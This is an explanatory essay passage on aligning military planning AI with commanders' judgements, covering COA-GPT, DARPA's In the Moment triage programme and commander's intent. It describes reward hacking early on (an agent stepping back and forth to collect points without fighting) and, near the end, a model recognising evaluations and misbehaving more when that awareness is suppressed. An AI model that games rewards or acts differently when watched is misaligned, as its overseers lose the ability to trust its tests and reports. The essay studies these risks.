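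An agent that stepped back and forth would therefore gain 0.0012 for each pair of moves. If it made a decision at each of the 5,000 steps allowed in a run, it could collect 3 points without fighting. That is less than it would earn for a clean victory but much more than for a defeat, so an agent that expected to lose would score higher by stepping back and forth. Corbett also mentions a small penalty for every step, which could remove this incentive. A tactical leader who watched one such run would see the problem as quickly as anyone watching the boat in CoastRunners.

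### The US Army researchers' proposal

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes that commanders and their staff guide planning systems while those systems learn. A system would suggest courses of action, which are candidate plans for an operation. Officers could rate the plans, compare them, or correct one by changing its actions. They could also announce a new objective or forbid an action. Madison and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how one system could learn from all these kinds of feedback, and how it could infer what people want from a long and complicated plan.

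Time would limit the number of questions. Under an Army rule, commands use one-third of the time before an operation for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates. With six hours available, the commander has two. If each comparison took five minutes, 24 comparisons would fill those two hours. The experiment on repairing a traffic reward used 361 per round. Madison and colleagues suggest that the system adapt to the time available. The commander might simply choose between plans when time is short and give detailed feedback when there is more.

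Feedback from several officers could reveal more faults, because a logistics officer and an intelligence officer know different things. But most existing methods either learn from one person or treat several people's answers as if they came from one. If four officers prefer a route and a fifth knows that the enemy has mined its bridge, an average of their ratings would probably still favour the route. Madison and colleagues list among the open problems how to pass on critical information that only a minority has. They suggest weighting answers by expertise, which would help here only if the system could identify the expert on bridges.

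They also want the system to retain expertise when officers move to new posts. A new commander would benefit from what the last one knew about the terrain, but may not share the last one's tolerance for casualties. The system would have to separate that knowledge from that tolerance, which is difficult if it only has a record of which plans the old commander preferred.

An enemy may also jam or cut communications. Madison and colleagues propose that systems learn to predict what separated units will do, and work out which information is most worth sending over a poor link. Losing contact also means that the commander can judge outcomes less often. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this is safe only if the world changes more slowly. In a battle, the system can control only the changes it causes itself, so a planner that loses contact might need to keep to the last plan the commander accepted,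 or to a narrower set of actions agreed in advance.

The proposal contains no experiment. Madison and colleagues expected small applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040.

### What researchers have tested so far

There seems to be no published trial in which commanders' judgements replaced a surrogate reward, although armed forces may have run unpublished ones. The closest test, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), came from the same laboratory as the proposal and appeared at the same NATO symposium. In it, a language model wrote plans for the wadi attack and revised them after written feedback.

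The feedback was the same for every plan. The first message told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to leave one bridge to the scouts and split most of the other units between two artillery targets. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Feedback raised the average score and made the scores more consistent, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's score.

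This shows that the model could follow corrections, and that these two corrections were good according to the same hand-written reward as before. But that means the surrogate was used to evaluate the human feedback instead of the other way round. The model also wasn't trained on the feedback and only used it to revise the current plan.

It is debatable whether the plans were better. The text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems, even without feedback, but it lost more friendly units and destroyed about as many enemy ones, so its extra points probably came from moving units across the river. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were higher because each unit received one order at the start, while the other systems could adjust throughout the battle. A commander might well have preferred a lower-scoring plan with fewer casualties, but Goecks and Waytowich didn't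 ask one to judge the plans.

Other studies test parts of the idea with people who aren't commanders. In *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people gave learning agents feedback in real time, and a model trained to imitate each person's feedback could then take over giving it. People who did better on cognitive tests tended to produce better agents, so the choice of expert may matter. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) looked for measures that predict which AI partners people prefer in the card game Hanabi. The measures' correlations with preference were only 0.2 to 0.5, so each explained at most a quarter of the variation. Since none of them worked well for a card game, it seems unlikely that a formula would work well for a command staff.

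To test this directly, researchers could train two planners in the same simulator, one on the usual points and one on points corrected using commanders' judgements. Other commanders could then judge the results without knowing which planner produced them.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, planned a blinded comparison of this kind for medical triage. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme about decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Medical professionals would see decisions made by a person, an algorithm matched to human attributes and an unmatched algorithm, without knowing which was which. They would then say which decision-maker they would trust with the job.

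The programme describes each person by a few attributes, some of which researchers identified by interviewing triage experts, as *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) explains. One is merit focus, or how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened. Another is affiliation focus, or how much the medic favours members of their own unit. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model scores every option on each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the person's profile.

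Suppose a medic has an affiliation focus of 0.8 and a merit focus of 0.3. Treating a soldier from the medic's unit first scores 0.9 on affiliation and 0.1 on merit, and treating a civilian first scores 0.1 and 0.8. If the formula adds up the differences, the first option is 0.3 away from the medic's profile and the second is 1.2 away, so the algorithm selects treating the soldier first.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The participants made triage decisions and then rated decision-makers that resembled them to different degrees. They trusted the more similar ones more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched and an unmatched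 algorithm, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's second-phase target is 85 percent, up from 60.

British and American researchers ran similar trials in England in October 2025. According to the UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was an AI. The government's March 2026 announcement gave no results.

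These are the best available results on matching algorithms to military decision-makers, but they measure willingness to delegate, not whether patients did better. The method also copies how a person decides, including preferences that the armed forces might not want. For example, a medic who treats friends first might trust an algorithm that does the same, but an army might reject it. If experts judged outcomes instead, they would at least see the patients who had to wait.

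### Asking the commander or building in the intent

*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense by Elise Annett and James Giordano, argues that asking a commander during an operation is too late, because by the time an AI asks for approval of a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the commander little choice. Asking for approval at every step would remove the advantage of speed. Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the system beforehand, as constraints and weights that guide all its decisions.

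In this scheme, slowly changing elements such as the mission and policy limits have a steady influence, while the weights on faster reactions to local events vary with the circumstances. The scheme would keep working when communications fail, which is a serious advantage over any method that requires contacting the commander. But the article reports no test and doesn't explain how a commander would find the right weights. The weights are also a surrogate reward, so they can be misspecified.

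Matt Turek, who managed In the Moment, gave the main objection when DARPA announced the programme. "Baking in one-size-fits-all risk values won't work", he said, because combat changes quickly and the commander's intent differs between scenarios. Annett and Giordano would reply that their weights respond to context, but someone still has to decide in advance how those weights should respond, including in situations nobody has foreseen.

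Modest evidence indicates that stating intent beforehand helps. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), 18 people described their strategies for the board game Risk. They found that plans constrained by these descriptions matched their intentions better than plans that ignored or opposed the descriptions. The players averaged 22 years old and had no military command, but the result suggests that a system can use a plain statement of strategy.

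The two approaches conflict less than the argument suggests. A commander who judges simulated operations during planning helps build in the intent beforehand, without having to express it as numbers. The system could start with firm limits, such as places it must never attack, and the commander could compare options where those limits leave a choice. These comparisons would set the weights the system uses when it loses contact. If higher command changes the objective, the old comparisons may no longer apply, and the system needs new ones or a fallback plan.

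### Judging simulations and approving live actions

The same commander may judge simulated operations and approve live ones, but these are different tasks. In training, the commander judges a simulated operation after seeing how it ended, and that judgment changes what the system will do in future. In a live operation, the commander permits or stops one action before its outcome is known, which usually doesn't change the system's policy.

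*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design with only the second kind of judgement. A simulation compares plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one. The commander sees the reasons for the recommendation and decides. If the simulation ignores escalation, all the plans on the list may have the same fault, and choosing the best of them won't correct the score that produced them.

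Training on these approvals would teach the system to write plans that look good in advance. A review after the operation would be better evidence, although it may arrive months later and can't show what the rejected plans would have done.

The commander can judge only what the simulation includes. Corbett's tool doesn't yet model reconnaissance or drones, and the enemy in the *COA-GPT* tests mostly held fixed positions. A plan that wins in those tests may fail against an enemy who adapts.

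Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. CNAS reports that in some safety tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A commander who approves of a model's conduct in simulated operations could therefore overestimate how well it would behave in live ones.

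CNAS also gives reasons to expect more misalignment in defence than elsewhere. War produces unfamiliar situations, and an enemy will try to create them. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require secrecy, deception and force, depending on who has authorised what. An officer may recognise the right behaviour in a particular case more easily than a developer can write a general rule for it. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

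That makes it important to decide which actions a system may take without approval. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision should depend on how well the system's values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. Trusting a system with every problem that might come up requires almost perfect alignment. A commander who has judged 24 simulated supply runs has some reason to let the system route a convoy, but very little to let it choose targets.
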